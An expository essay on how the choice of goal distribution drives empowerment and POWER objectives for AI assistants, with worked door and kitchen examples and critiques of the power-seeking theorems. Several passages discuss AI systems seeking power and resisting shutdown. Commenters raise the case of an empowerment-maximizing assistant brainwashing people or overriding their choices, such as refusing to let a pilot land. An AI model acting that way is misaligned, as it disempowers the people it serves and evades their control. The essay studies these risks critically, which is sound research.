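# How the choice of goal distribution shapes empowerment-based objectives for AI assistants

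## Helping someone without knowing what they want

Empowerment-based objectives are meant for AI assistants that have to help a person without knowing what the person wants. The assistant tries to increase the person's ability to achieve whatever goal they choose. Researchers first proposed the idea in the mid-2000s for robots and animals acting on their own behalf. A more common alternative is for the assistant to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and then help with that goal.

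The two approaches lead to different actions when the assistant must act before it has enough evidence of the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates several doors. The person wants to get to door C. A robot that infers goals can mistake C for B and open the wrong door. A robot that tries to increase the number of places the person can reach opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person does not fit through, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C. The person can then get to C even if the robot hasn't identified that goal.

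### The vocabulary of decisions

Both approaches describe the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The situation might be, for example, a person coming down to the kitchen in the morning.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In one state, there is coffee in the cupboard but no milk in the fridge. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as walking to the corner shop. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over several actions, to every state. For example, the person might go to the shop whenever there is no milk and make coffee whenever there is some. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. The shop is open four mornings in five, so the person comes back with milk with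 probability 0.8 and otherwise gives up. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, here 1 for sitting down with a white coffee, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else.

The *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a coffee two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a coffee now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another reading of the same number: at every step there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops and no more reward comes. In the kitchen, that is a one-in-ten chance per step that the phone rings and the morning is over. Finally, the *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from it under a given policy π:

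V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

For the kitchen without milk, this comes to 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. If an assistant has already bought the milk, coffee is one step away and the value is 0.9.

That calculation assumes a particular reward function, but the assistant does not know which one the person has. The *goal set* is the list of goals that the assistant considers, such as white coffee, black coffee and cycling to work. The *goal distribution* gives each goal a weight, for example 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A goal with a small weight can still affect the assistant's choices slightly, but a goal outside the set has no effect, however much the person wants it.

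### Working out the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximizes. Economists have long done much the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes a labour economist who infers workers' preferences from the job offers they accept, and a marketing analyst who infers customers' preferences from the coupons they redeem.

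Learning what a person wants by passively watching them has two drawbacks for an assistant, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with the example of making coffee. A robot that copies the reward function it observes will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. And a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot little. They would teach it more by explaining the steps and showing where the spare supplies are. The paper therefore proposes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the person observes. The assistant starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the person does.

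In one example, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The assistant should therefore make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, make only staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and otherwise hedge by making 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.51. Two paperclips would be the person's best choice in isolation, but they could lead the assistant to make 90 more, for a total value of about 47. Making one of each suggests that the person is nearly indifferent, and if the assistant responds by making 50 of each, the total is 51. The person therefore has a reason to choose items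 that show the assistant what they want, even if those items are worth slightly less.

For years researchers could solve such games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) raised that number to more than 10^400, using a version of Minecraft where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. A simulated builder working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it completed about 80% with 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

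So inferring a person's goal can work at scale, given a distribution over goals and a model of how the person acts. Laidlaw and colleagues drew the goals from a dataset of houses and trained the assistant against a model of how people build. An assistance game therefore has a goal set and a goal distribution, as an empowerment objective does, but the assistant keeps correcting the weights on the goals as it observes the person's behaviour. This correction works as long as the true goal is in the set and the model of the person is roughly right.

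### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

That last condition is the weak point. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π and reflects the person's good sense, habits and biases. An observer sees only this policy, π = p(R). The paper assumes the observer knows π perfectly in every state, so watching for longer would add nothing.

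Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward to that policy, namely the one that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything a person does. For example, someone who pours a coffee each morning could like coffee and plan well, loathe coffee and reliably do the opposite of what serves them, or want nothing at all and act out of habit.

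A wrong choice can lead to large regret, which is the gap between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy followed. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong point out that for any policy the assistant adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible, and behaviour alone cannot rule out that reward function.

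Preferring simple explanations does not remove this result, though it usually removes results of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. If the reward in the true pair (p, R) has its sign reversed, and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The two reversals add almost nothing to the program, so a person's wishes and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The empty explanations are even simpler, because a short program turns any policy into "wants nothing, acts by habit". An explanation that people would accept as correct has to record how biased the person is and where. It has to include facts like one experiment's finding that the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, apparently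 more for chocolate than for wine.

This second part of the argument is less solid than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can rig a language so that the true pair has the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language and conjecture that the true pair is complex, but their support for this is mostly qualitative. They also point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and often agree. People must therefore share what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. A designer could build some of these into an assistant.

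Building in wrong assumptions about behaviour is risky, though. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later theory. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the problem by training on behaviour for which the true reward is already known, and they come close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark. Their method requires people to behave in use as they did in training. It suits a robot arm whose task an experimenter has set, but it is harder to see how anyone would know the true reward for what people want out of a week or a career.

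Another option is to keep every reward function that the evidence allows, rather than choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the feasible set and optimize for the worst case within it.

### Widening what a person can do

The other approach comes from work that did not involve assisting anyone. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a substitute for utility functions that designers have to write anew for each system and task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a human. They also noticed that players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Different actions can have the same result, so instead of counting actions, they defined empowerment as a channel capacity,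 the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what it later senses.

Even this definition requires deciding which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results are the same to someone who looks only at which page is showing, but different to someone who also feels which hand moved. They judge the difference by what the agent itself can sense, so the answer depends on its sensors.

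In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) had a robot act to increase a human's empowerment. They hoped this would serve some of the purposes of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws without requiring the robot to understand a concept like "harm". In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but does not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only while the person is close enough to walk through. The robot's position makes no difference when the robot is far away, but crowding the person lowers their empowerment. Salge and Polani do not present the measure as a complete ethics for robots.

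Du and colleagues turned the proposal into a training method by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward, and tested a substitute measure that needs less computation with real users. Besides handling uncertainty about goals, they wanted to keep the person in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, a robot can clear a path or carry the person down it, and only clearing a path leaves the person in charge. In their simulations, blocks hemmed in a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and goal inference considered only two candidate goals. When the true goal was one of the two, goal inference always succeeded and took fewer steps than the empowerment method. When the true goal was missing, goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time, against 100% for empowerment. The goal-inference assistant would push a block onto the spot the person wanted to reach,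 and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) made goals explicit again in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They represent each possible goal as a set of states, and their assistant neither knows nor forms beliefs about which goal a person has. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) objected that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, and based their own measure on roughly how many goals a person can attain. They argue against inferring goals on the grounds that human goals change, behaviour does not identify them, and predictions of them stay uncertain. They also hold that assistance games need a true and identifiable utility function. Identifiability seems too strong a requirement, since the assistant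 in the staples example can do well without ever determining θ exactly.

The 2018 theorem applies to Heitzig and Potham's assistant as well as to methods that infer what a person wants. To judge whether someone could attain a goal, the assistant needs a model of what that person would do if they had that goal. This model is a planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The assistant does not need the person's reward function, but it still depends on an assumption about how people act on their goals.

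Heitzig and Potham's objective also depends on a list of goals. They require that every state belong to at least one possible goal, but many lists meet that requirement, and they expect designers to use language models to help write one. In the 2025 version, they considered making each final state its own goal but decided against it, partly because that set "would not behave well under world model refinements".

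The kitchen example shows why such refinements matter. Suppose the assistant has time for one errand. Buying milk raises the value of the white-coffee goal from 0.65 to 0.9, and pumping up a soft bicycle tyre raises the value of the cycling-to-work goal from 0.5 to 0.9. If these two goals have equal weight, the average gain is about 0.13 for the milk and 0.20 for the tyre, so the assistant pumps up the tyre. If the designer replaces white coffee with latte, flat white and cappuccino as separate goals, again with equal weights, the average gain is about 0.19 for the milk and 0.10 for the tyre. The assistant now buys the milk, although only the list of goals has changed.

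Du and colleagues' robot similarly left door D closed because someone had decided to count two routes to the same place as one option. If an assistant measures a person's ability to reach goals they may never have, who chooses those goals, and how does a different choice change the assistant's behaviour?

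## Power as an average over possible goals

The kitchen example scored an errand by averaging over a list of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used the same kind of average as a general definition of power. They were not designing assistants. They wanted to know whether a machine that pursues some objective of its own would tend to seek power on the way, so they needed a definition that did not rest on one particular objective. They borrowed it from philosophers who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is the average, over a goal distribution D, of how well an agent could do from a state s:

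POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ], where R is a random draw from D

### What each part does

R is one reward function, and V*_R(s, γ) is its optimal value, the total discounted reward from s under the best policy for R. The expectation E averages over draws of R, so a goal with twice the weight counts twice as much.

R(s) is the reward for already being in s. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent doesn't control where it starts, so this reward shouldn't count as power. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every later step gets γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by the factor makes both totals 1, so POWER is on the scale of reward per step.

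The formula uses the best policy for each reward function separately and then takes the average, so it describes someone who will know their own goal by the time they act. Suppose someone has red, blue and green paint and is equally likely to want each colour. They get the right colour every time if they choose a pot after they know what they want, but only one time in three if they have to choose beforehand. Averaging over the reward functions first and then picking the best policy would measure the second situation, and the result could never be higher than POWER.

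Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution in which every state gets its own random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states takes the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n states to settle in, POWER is n/(n + 1). If the agent can stay where it is but can visit the neighbouring state only every other step, its POWER is lower than with two states to settle in, at about 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

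### A person's power beside an assistant

This definition covers a single agent that plans perfectly. An assistant has to calculate a person's POWER in a world that the assistant's own actions change. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the person faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the assistant is part of the environment. The assistant can then compare policies by the POWER that each would leave the person. The person's policy varies with R, but the assistant does not know R, so it must choose one policy for the whole goal distribution. That policy can still respond to what the person does.

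People also plan imperfectly. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly means the person is able to win lotteries. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with a function that takes a reward function and returns the best policy the agent knows about. This function is a planner in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and it likewise can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

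The replacement can reverse which choice has more POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going left gives access to two easily found final states. Going right gives access to three, but reaching each of two of them requires finding one specific action among an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Someone who will never find the two hidden actions has 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. An assistant that treated this person as a perfect planner would steer them right, even though they can reach fewer final states there.

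Turner had earlier avoided the problem by measuring the machine's own abilities. Attainable utility preservation, as that method is called, penalizes an AI agent for changing how well it could pursue randomly generated goals, in the hope that it will break fewer things. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, objected in an interview that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss seems to be the vase owner's. Turner replied that the human's range of actions is hard to quantify, and that the robot's abilities are some guide to the human's as long as the human can still correct the robot. Turner added that their abilities can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

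Results about an agent's own POWER do not apply to the people around it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when a POWER-seeking agent disempowers others. With several people, a designer must also decide how to combine their abilities, and Heitzig and Potham use a separate function for that.

### Three doors

A small example shows how the goal distribution affects the assistant's choice. A person stands in a hallway, and the assistant can open one of three doors or do nothing. The person's five possible goals are a red mural, a blue mural, a green mural, medical treatment and going home. If the assistant opens Door A, the person is certain to get whichever mural they want but cannot get treatment or go home. Door B guarantees treatment or going home, whichever the person pursues, but makes the murals impossible. Door C gives the person a 0.45 chance of achieving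 whichever goal they pursue, and doing nothing leaves them a 0.2 chance.

These chances allow for the person's own mistakes. They do not have to add up to 1, because each is the chance of reaching a goal if the person tries for that goal. Suppose every goal takes one step to reach and gives a reward of 1 per step once reached, and the person then stays there. A goal the person can reach with probability p has an expected value of p × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in the formula gives p. The score of an action is then the sum of each goal's chance times its weight over the five goals. If the murals have a total weight of m, the scores are as follows.

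| Assistant's action | Chance of a chosen mural | Chance of treatment or home, if chosen | Score | Score at m = 0.6 | Score at m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Door A | 1 | 0 | m | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Open Door B | 0 | 1 | 1 − m | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Open Door C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A maximizer opens Door A when m is 0.6, the value given by equal weights on the five goals, and Door B when m is 0.3. Its choice switches abruptly at m = 0.5. At m = 0.51, Door A scores only 0.02 higher than Door B, but for a person who needs treatment, one door offers no chance of getting it and the other guarantees it.

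Door C never has the highest score, because either m or 1 − m is always at least 0.5. Yet it is the only door that improves on doing nothing for every goal. Opening Door A lowers the chance of treatment from 0.2 to zero, but better access to murals makes up for that loss in the average.

### Dependence on the weights

The choice between A and B depends on m, so the meaning of m matters. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives three interpretations of a distribution over a person's rewards: a prior over what this person wants, a set of skills the person may try to carry out, or a population of people with different objectives. The paper's guarantee assumes a uniform distribution.

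The readings require different evidence. If m = 0.6 is a prior, this person probably wants a mural, and the assistant could ask. If it describes a population, six in ten people who come through the hallway want a mural. Always opening Door A then fails the other four, even if a survey confirms the figure. If the weights cover a set of skills, they need not be probabilities. They can express how much the designer cares about each ability, in which case no observation of the person could show them to be wrong.

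The size of each reward also acts as a weight. The example gives every goal a reward of 1, so treatment counts only as much as a blue mural. If treatment had a reward of 3 and the goals kept equal weights, Door B would score 0.8 and Door A 0.6, so the assistant would open Door B. A designer who gives every goal the same reward is therefore also judging how much treatment matters.

An average can also favour an action that is worse for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes a small environment where one route leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, although the second route is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Similarly, if Door C's chances in the hallway rose from 0.45 to 0.65, it would have a higher equally weighted average than Door A, although Door A would still be better for three of the five goals.

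Turner and colleagues state that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if D puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. They respond with theorems about what holds for most ways of reassigning rewards to states.

### Dependence on the list of goals

Suppose the designer adds two goals, catching a train and visiting a friend, that the person can reach only through Door B. With equal weights on all seven goals, Door A scores 3/7 (about 0.43) and Door B scores 4/7 (about 0.57). The assistant now opens Door B, even though the doors and the first five goals have not changed.

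If the assistant can learn, leaving a goal out is much worse than giving it a small weight. An assistant that gave medical treatment a weight of 0.01 can raise that weight when a person asks for a doctor, until treatment dominates the score. A missing goal has a weight of zero, and because updating on evidence multiplies the old weight, it stays at zero whatever the person says or does.

A designer needs to list only the goals that the person is more likely to achieve under some of the assistant's actions than under others. If the person can charge their phone equally well whatever the assistant does, adding that goal changes all four scores but not their order, provided the other goals keep their relative weights. However, the designer has to know which goals the assistant's choice of action affects before writing the list.

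### Dependence on granularity

The example has three murals because each colour is counted as a separate goal. With n colours and equal weights on all the goals, Door A scores n/(n + 2) and Door B scores 2/(n + 2). If "a mural" is a single goal, the scores are 1/3 and 2/3, and the assistant opens B. With two colours the doors tie, with three A is ahead by 0.6 to 0.4, and with ten A scores 0.83. A designer could bring Door A's score as close to 1 as they liked by listing more colours.

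Splitting a goal can also favour Door B. If the designer keeps three colours but splits treatment into surgery, medication and physiotherapy, Door B is ahead again by 4/7 to 3/7. Adding the train and the friend gave the same result, but this time the designer has added nothing new for the person to want.

The same thing happens when nobody writes a list of goals. Under the distribution that gives every state its own random reward, Door A leads to three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while Door B leads to two and has 2/3. If the model leaves out the mural's colour, Door A drops to 1/2. Which goals count then depends on how a programmer defined the state space, and the programmer may have had reasons unrelated to what people want.

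Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses redescription to challenge the claim that AI systems will resist being shut down. That claim rests partly on the argument that shutdown is one state while staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorems most reward functions favour going there. A defender could accept that result, but then designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it gives up counting states as a way of predicting behaviour. Such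 counts are important in that literature. For example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) links proportionally larger sets of outcomes to proportionally stronger tendencies.

Thorstad also argues that adding options does not make a person more likely to want them. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her does not become more likely to commit a crime because blackmail and murder are also possible. Likewise, a new shade of green in the paint shop does not make the person in the hallway less likely to need a doctor. This is a strong objection to weighting goals equally if the weights are a prior about what the person wants. The objection is weaker if the designer openly values a choice of colours for its own sake, but the designer then has to defend that value.

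One remedy is to fix the total weight on murals, m, and then divide it among the colours. Splitting a colour into shades then leaves Door A's score at m. However, the designer has to specify m, which wasn't necessary with equal weights. The scores also still depend somewhat on how finely the goals are divided. If "a mural" is one goal, a door that offers only a red mural scores m, the same as Door A. If the three colours are separate goals with equal weights, it scores m/3. With the coarser description, the score doesn't reflect the loss of a choice of colour that some people would care about.

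Klyubin and colleagues count results as different if the agent's sensors can distinguish them. The same rule gives a definite answer for a person, but hardly the right one, because people can tell apart many shades of blue that they have no preference between.

### Equal weights and ignorance

The usual argument for equal weights is that the assistant does not know what the person wants and so has no reason to favour one goal over another. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists three conditions that such ignorance seems to permit us to place on the probabilities of different goals: they should stay the same if any two outcomes swap utilities, rule out no assignment of utilities in advance, and give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Tarsney is writing about AI agents whose goals are unknown, but the same reasoning would apply to a person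 whose goals are unknown.

These conditions assume that the outcomes have already been divided up, and the ranking of the doors depends on how that is done. On Tarsney's simplest measure, one option gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. This measure does not rank Doors A and B, because each allows things that the other rules out. A looser version allows goals to be relabelled. Door A then gives more power than Door B, because the three goals achievable with certainty through Door A include a copy of the two achievable through Door B. If the colours are merged into one goal, Door B includes a copy of Door A, and the ranking reverses. Tarsney concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals.

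Probability theorists have long known this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that cases get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. For a die, the rule gives a six a probability of 1/6 if the cases are the six faces, but 1/2 if the cases are "six" and "not six". Joseph Bertrand published a harder version in 1889, about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on which cases are treated as equally likely. It is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre along a radius is chosen at random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle.

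The die question is easy to answer because the die's faces are physically alike and "not six" covers five of the six. The physicist E. T. Jaynes looked for a similar answer to Bertrand's question. He argued that since the question does not specify the circle's size or position, the probabilities should not depend on them either. This requirement gives the answer 1/2.

The same test settles part of the three-door problem. Swapping red and blue leaves the doors unchanged, which supports giving those two colours equal weight, and the same holds for treatment and home. But swapping red and treatment changes what is behind Doors A and B, so the symmetry between the colours does not determine m.

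## Arguments that the choice hardly matters

Two arguments suggest that the designer need not settle m, the total weight on murals, because almost any goal distribution would lead the assistant to the same action. The first is that, given enough time, gathering options first is the better strategy, whatever the goal. The second is that most goal distributions favour the door with more options behind it.

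### Patience

Jacob Cannell makes the argument from patience in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argues that a future AI system that surpasses humans can be safe without a detailed model of human values, as long as it empowers people. The argument has four steps, pieced together here from the post and the discussion below it.

1. Some utility function over states of the world, added up over time with a discount factor γ, comes close to describing what a person values. Nobody knows which function it is.
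2. As γ approaches 1, the best plan for almost any such function becomes nearly the same as the best plan for gaining power.
3. People care enough about the future for their own γ to be in that range.
4. An assistant that maximizes a person's power will therefore follow roughly the plan that the person's own values would recommend.

Cannell calls the shared plan a "convergent golden path".

Suppose, for example, that the assistant in the three-door hallway can also fetch a master key, which takes ten extra steps but makes the person certain to reach whichever of the five goals they want. Every goal then scores γ¹⁰, so the average is γ¹⁰ whatever the weights. With γ = 0.9 that is about 0.35, and the assistant still opens Door A or Door B depending on m. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.90, and the assistant fetches the key for any m between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Listing ten colours of mural no longer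 changes the choice either, because it raises Door A's score only to 0.83.

Without the key, patience makes no difference. Door A scores m and Door B scores 1 − m at every γ, because a person who goes through one door can never reach what is behind the other. Step 2 is plausible when people can use what they gain to pursue any goal later, as they can with a key or money. It fails when an early choice permanently rules out some goals. Cannell cites existing convergence theorems for this step, but does not show that most of an assistant's choices are like the key.

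In support of step 3, Cannell points out that 32 years contain about 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, far more steps than in the experiments where seeking empowerment already helps artificial agents. But the score depends on how much the person minds the delay itself, and counting time in smaller steps brings γ closer to 1 without changing that. If each step in the hallway becomes ten, a γ of 0.9 becomes about 0.9895, fetching the key takes 100 steps, and its score is still 0.35.

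Cannell also argues for the same conclusion from value drift. People's values change over time, so errors in predicting them grow, and the right forecast of someone's values in the far future is therefore a maximum-entropy distribution, the one most spread out over the possible utility functions. Cannell holds that empowering the person is equivalent to optimizing for that distribution. On a finite list of goals, though, that distribution gives every goal equal weight, so it depends on how the designer divides up the goals.

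### People who want to use their options

Several replies to Cannell concern what happens after a person has gathered power. The commenter Charlie Steiner compares a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some of it stops in a nearby pond, but much of it ends up in the ocean, which is a problem because "too many rivers all lead to it". An assistant that only wants someone to be powerful has a reason to stop them from using up their power, and even to persuade them to want power for its own sake, which would leave people with the same values whatever they valued at the start.

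Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares this worry. Byrnes adds that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, even if evolution gave them those wants because they led to power. In Byrnes's example, an assistant could spend Monday gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power. Either way the person is more powerful from Tuesday on, and Byrnes does not see how a formula for empowerment would score the first option higher.

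A patient assistant might hoard. Suppose each step of waiting raises what a person can get by 2%. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step multiplies the value by 0.9 × 1.02, or about 0.92, so the person should use what they have now. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the value by about 1.01, so waiting is better. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the person gets nothing as long as the growth continues.

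Cannell accepts that a long view favours saving over spending, and that an assistant maximizing only empowerment would always pass up short-term pleasures such as an expensive meal. Cannell therefore proposes learning people's short-term wants from them and using empowerment for the long term, which is why the title includes "(almost)". But then the assistant must again infer what people want, and the designer must decide how much weight to give each part and where the short term ends. As another commenter points out, an early cut-off makes the assistant short-sighted, and a late one means it never lets people spend their money.

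That commenter cites a test in which Du and colleagues' assistant helped a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant kept the craft hovering and prevented the pilot from landing. Cannell replies that the game is too short for convergence, and that a safe landing would preserve more options than hovering if fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live afterward. That seems right about the spacecraft, but it supports Cannell's claim only for goals that leave the person with more options in the end.

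Some people want to give up options. The same commenter mentions environmentalists who have themselves tied to trees, and another asks about someone who decides to die after 500 years of life. Cannell concedes that the convergence fails for a person who wants to die, but argues that a fully aligned system would prevent suicide. Cannell also allows that an assistant empowering a fixed group of people might try to stop them from having children. The weights still matter for people with such goals, because the assistant acts as if those goals had zero weight.

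Convergence also does not determine who benefits in the end. Cannell argues that if advanced AI benefits from seeking empowerment and has models of itself and others, an altruistic system differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes. Cannell takes this as a sign that building the altruistic kind may be easier than people expect, but accepts that both would act alike at first. Even a machine built only to make paperclips would start by gathering resources. Byrnes similarly argues that the values furthest from empowerment determine what the future contains. In the hallway, fetching the key is a good first step for all five goals, but someone still has to choose a door afterwards.

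### Relabelling the goals

The counting argument holds even for impatient agents. It comes from theorems that Turner and colleagues used to answer the worry that POWER is sensitive to the goal distribution. A *permutation* of a reward function assigns the same values to different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: the player is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry, or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four.

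The theorem applies when one set of options *contains a copy* of another, meaning that everything in the second set is also in the first after some pairs of outcomes swap labels. Under Tarsney's looser measure of power, Door A's options contain a copy of Door B's.

Thorstad sets out what Turner and colleagues prove about cases where one state's options contain a copy of another's. For any goal distribution over finitely many reward functions, consider all the distributions that relabelling the outcomes can turn it into. At least as many of these give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. This is what "most" means in the theorem, so an even split would satisfy it.

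The table applies this count to Doors A and B.

| Goals on the list | Weights before relabelling | Versions that favour Door A | Versions that favour Door B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours, treatment, home | All on one goal | 3 | 2 |
| Three colours, treatment, home | 0.6 on one goal, 0.1 on each of the others | 3 | 2 |
| Three colours, treatment, home | Equal | 1 | 0 |
| Mural, treatment, home | All on one goal | 1 | 2 |
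| Ten colours, treatment, home | All on one goal | 10 | 2 |

With three colours, three fifths of the versions favour Door A. If the designer merges the murals into one outcome, two thirds favour Door B. The theorem holds in both cases, but the count depends on how finely the designer divides outcomes, just as equal weights do. The count also leaves out Door C, which covers more goals than Door A but makes none of them certain, so neither door contains a copy of the other.

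Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that do not choose optimally. They assume only that the agent's decision procedure has an adjustable input, such as a reward function, and they call the procedure *retargetable* if relabelling the input can redirect its choice. In a toy example, the input is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent picks outcome X if the number is 1 and Y otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the agent from X to Y, so five of the six inputs lead to Y.

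The general proof counts in the same way. Suppose every input leading to X has n relabelled versions that lead to Y, and no two inputs leading to X share these versions. Then at least n times as many inputs lead to Y as to X. With ten colours, Door A has room for five separate copies of Door B, which matches the ratio of ten to two in the table.

An assistant that maximizes POWER is a procedure of this kind, with the goal distribution as its input. If it opens Door B under one distribution, relabelling the goals can make it open Door A. Outside trivial cases, such as an agent that picks an outcome at random, the theorem applies only because changing the input changes the decision. It is therefore an odd basis for claiming that the choice of distribution hardly matters.

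Turner and Tadepalli also expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. They give the example of DQN, an early algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no relabelling of the rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that explores the whole level can be directed anywhere in it by changing the rewards. By the same reasoning, a more capable assistant would follow the designer's goal distribution more closely, including any mistakes in it.

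### From most distributions to one

A designer has to pick one distribution, and a majority among relabelled versions is weak evidence about which one to pick. Suppose a survey of people in the hallway leads the designer to put a weight of 0.6 on treatment and 0.1 on each other goal. Door B then scores 0.7 and Door A scores 0.3. Three fifths of the relabelled versions favour Door A, but those versions move the 0.6 weight from treatment to a mural, which contradicts the survey.

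Counting every relabelled version equally also reintroduces equal weights. Whatever weights the designer started with, each of the five goals has an average weight of 1/5 across all the versions, so Door A's average score is 0.6, the same as under equal weights.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two readings of "most" in these theorems. On an internal reading, the claim is about how an agent with a given distribution will act. But such an agent maximizes expected reward under its own distribution, which already includes its uncertainty, so what would happen under other distributions is irrelevant to it. On an external reading, the claim is that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other distributions. That requires an argument about how people design and train the system, and Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing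 about designers.

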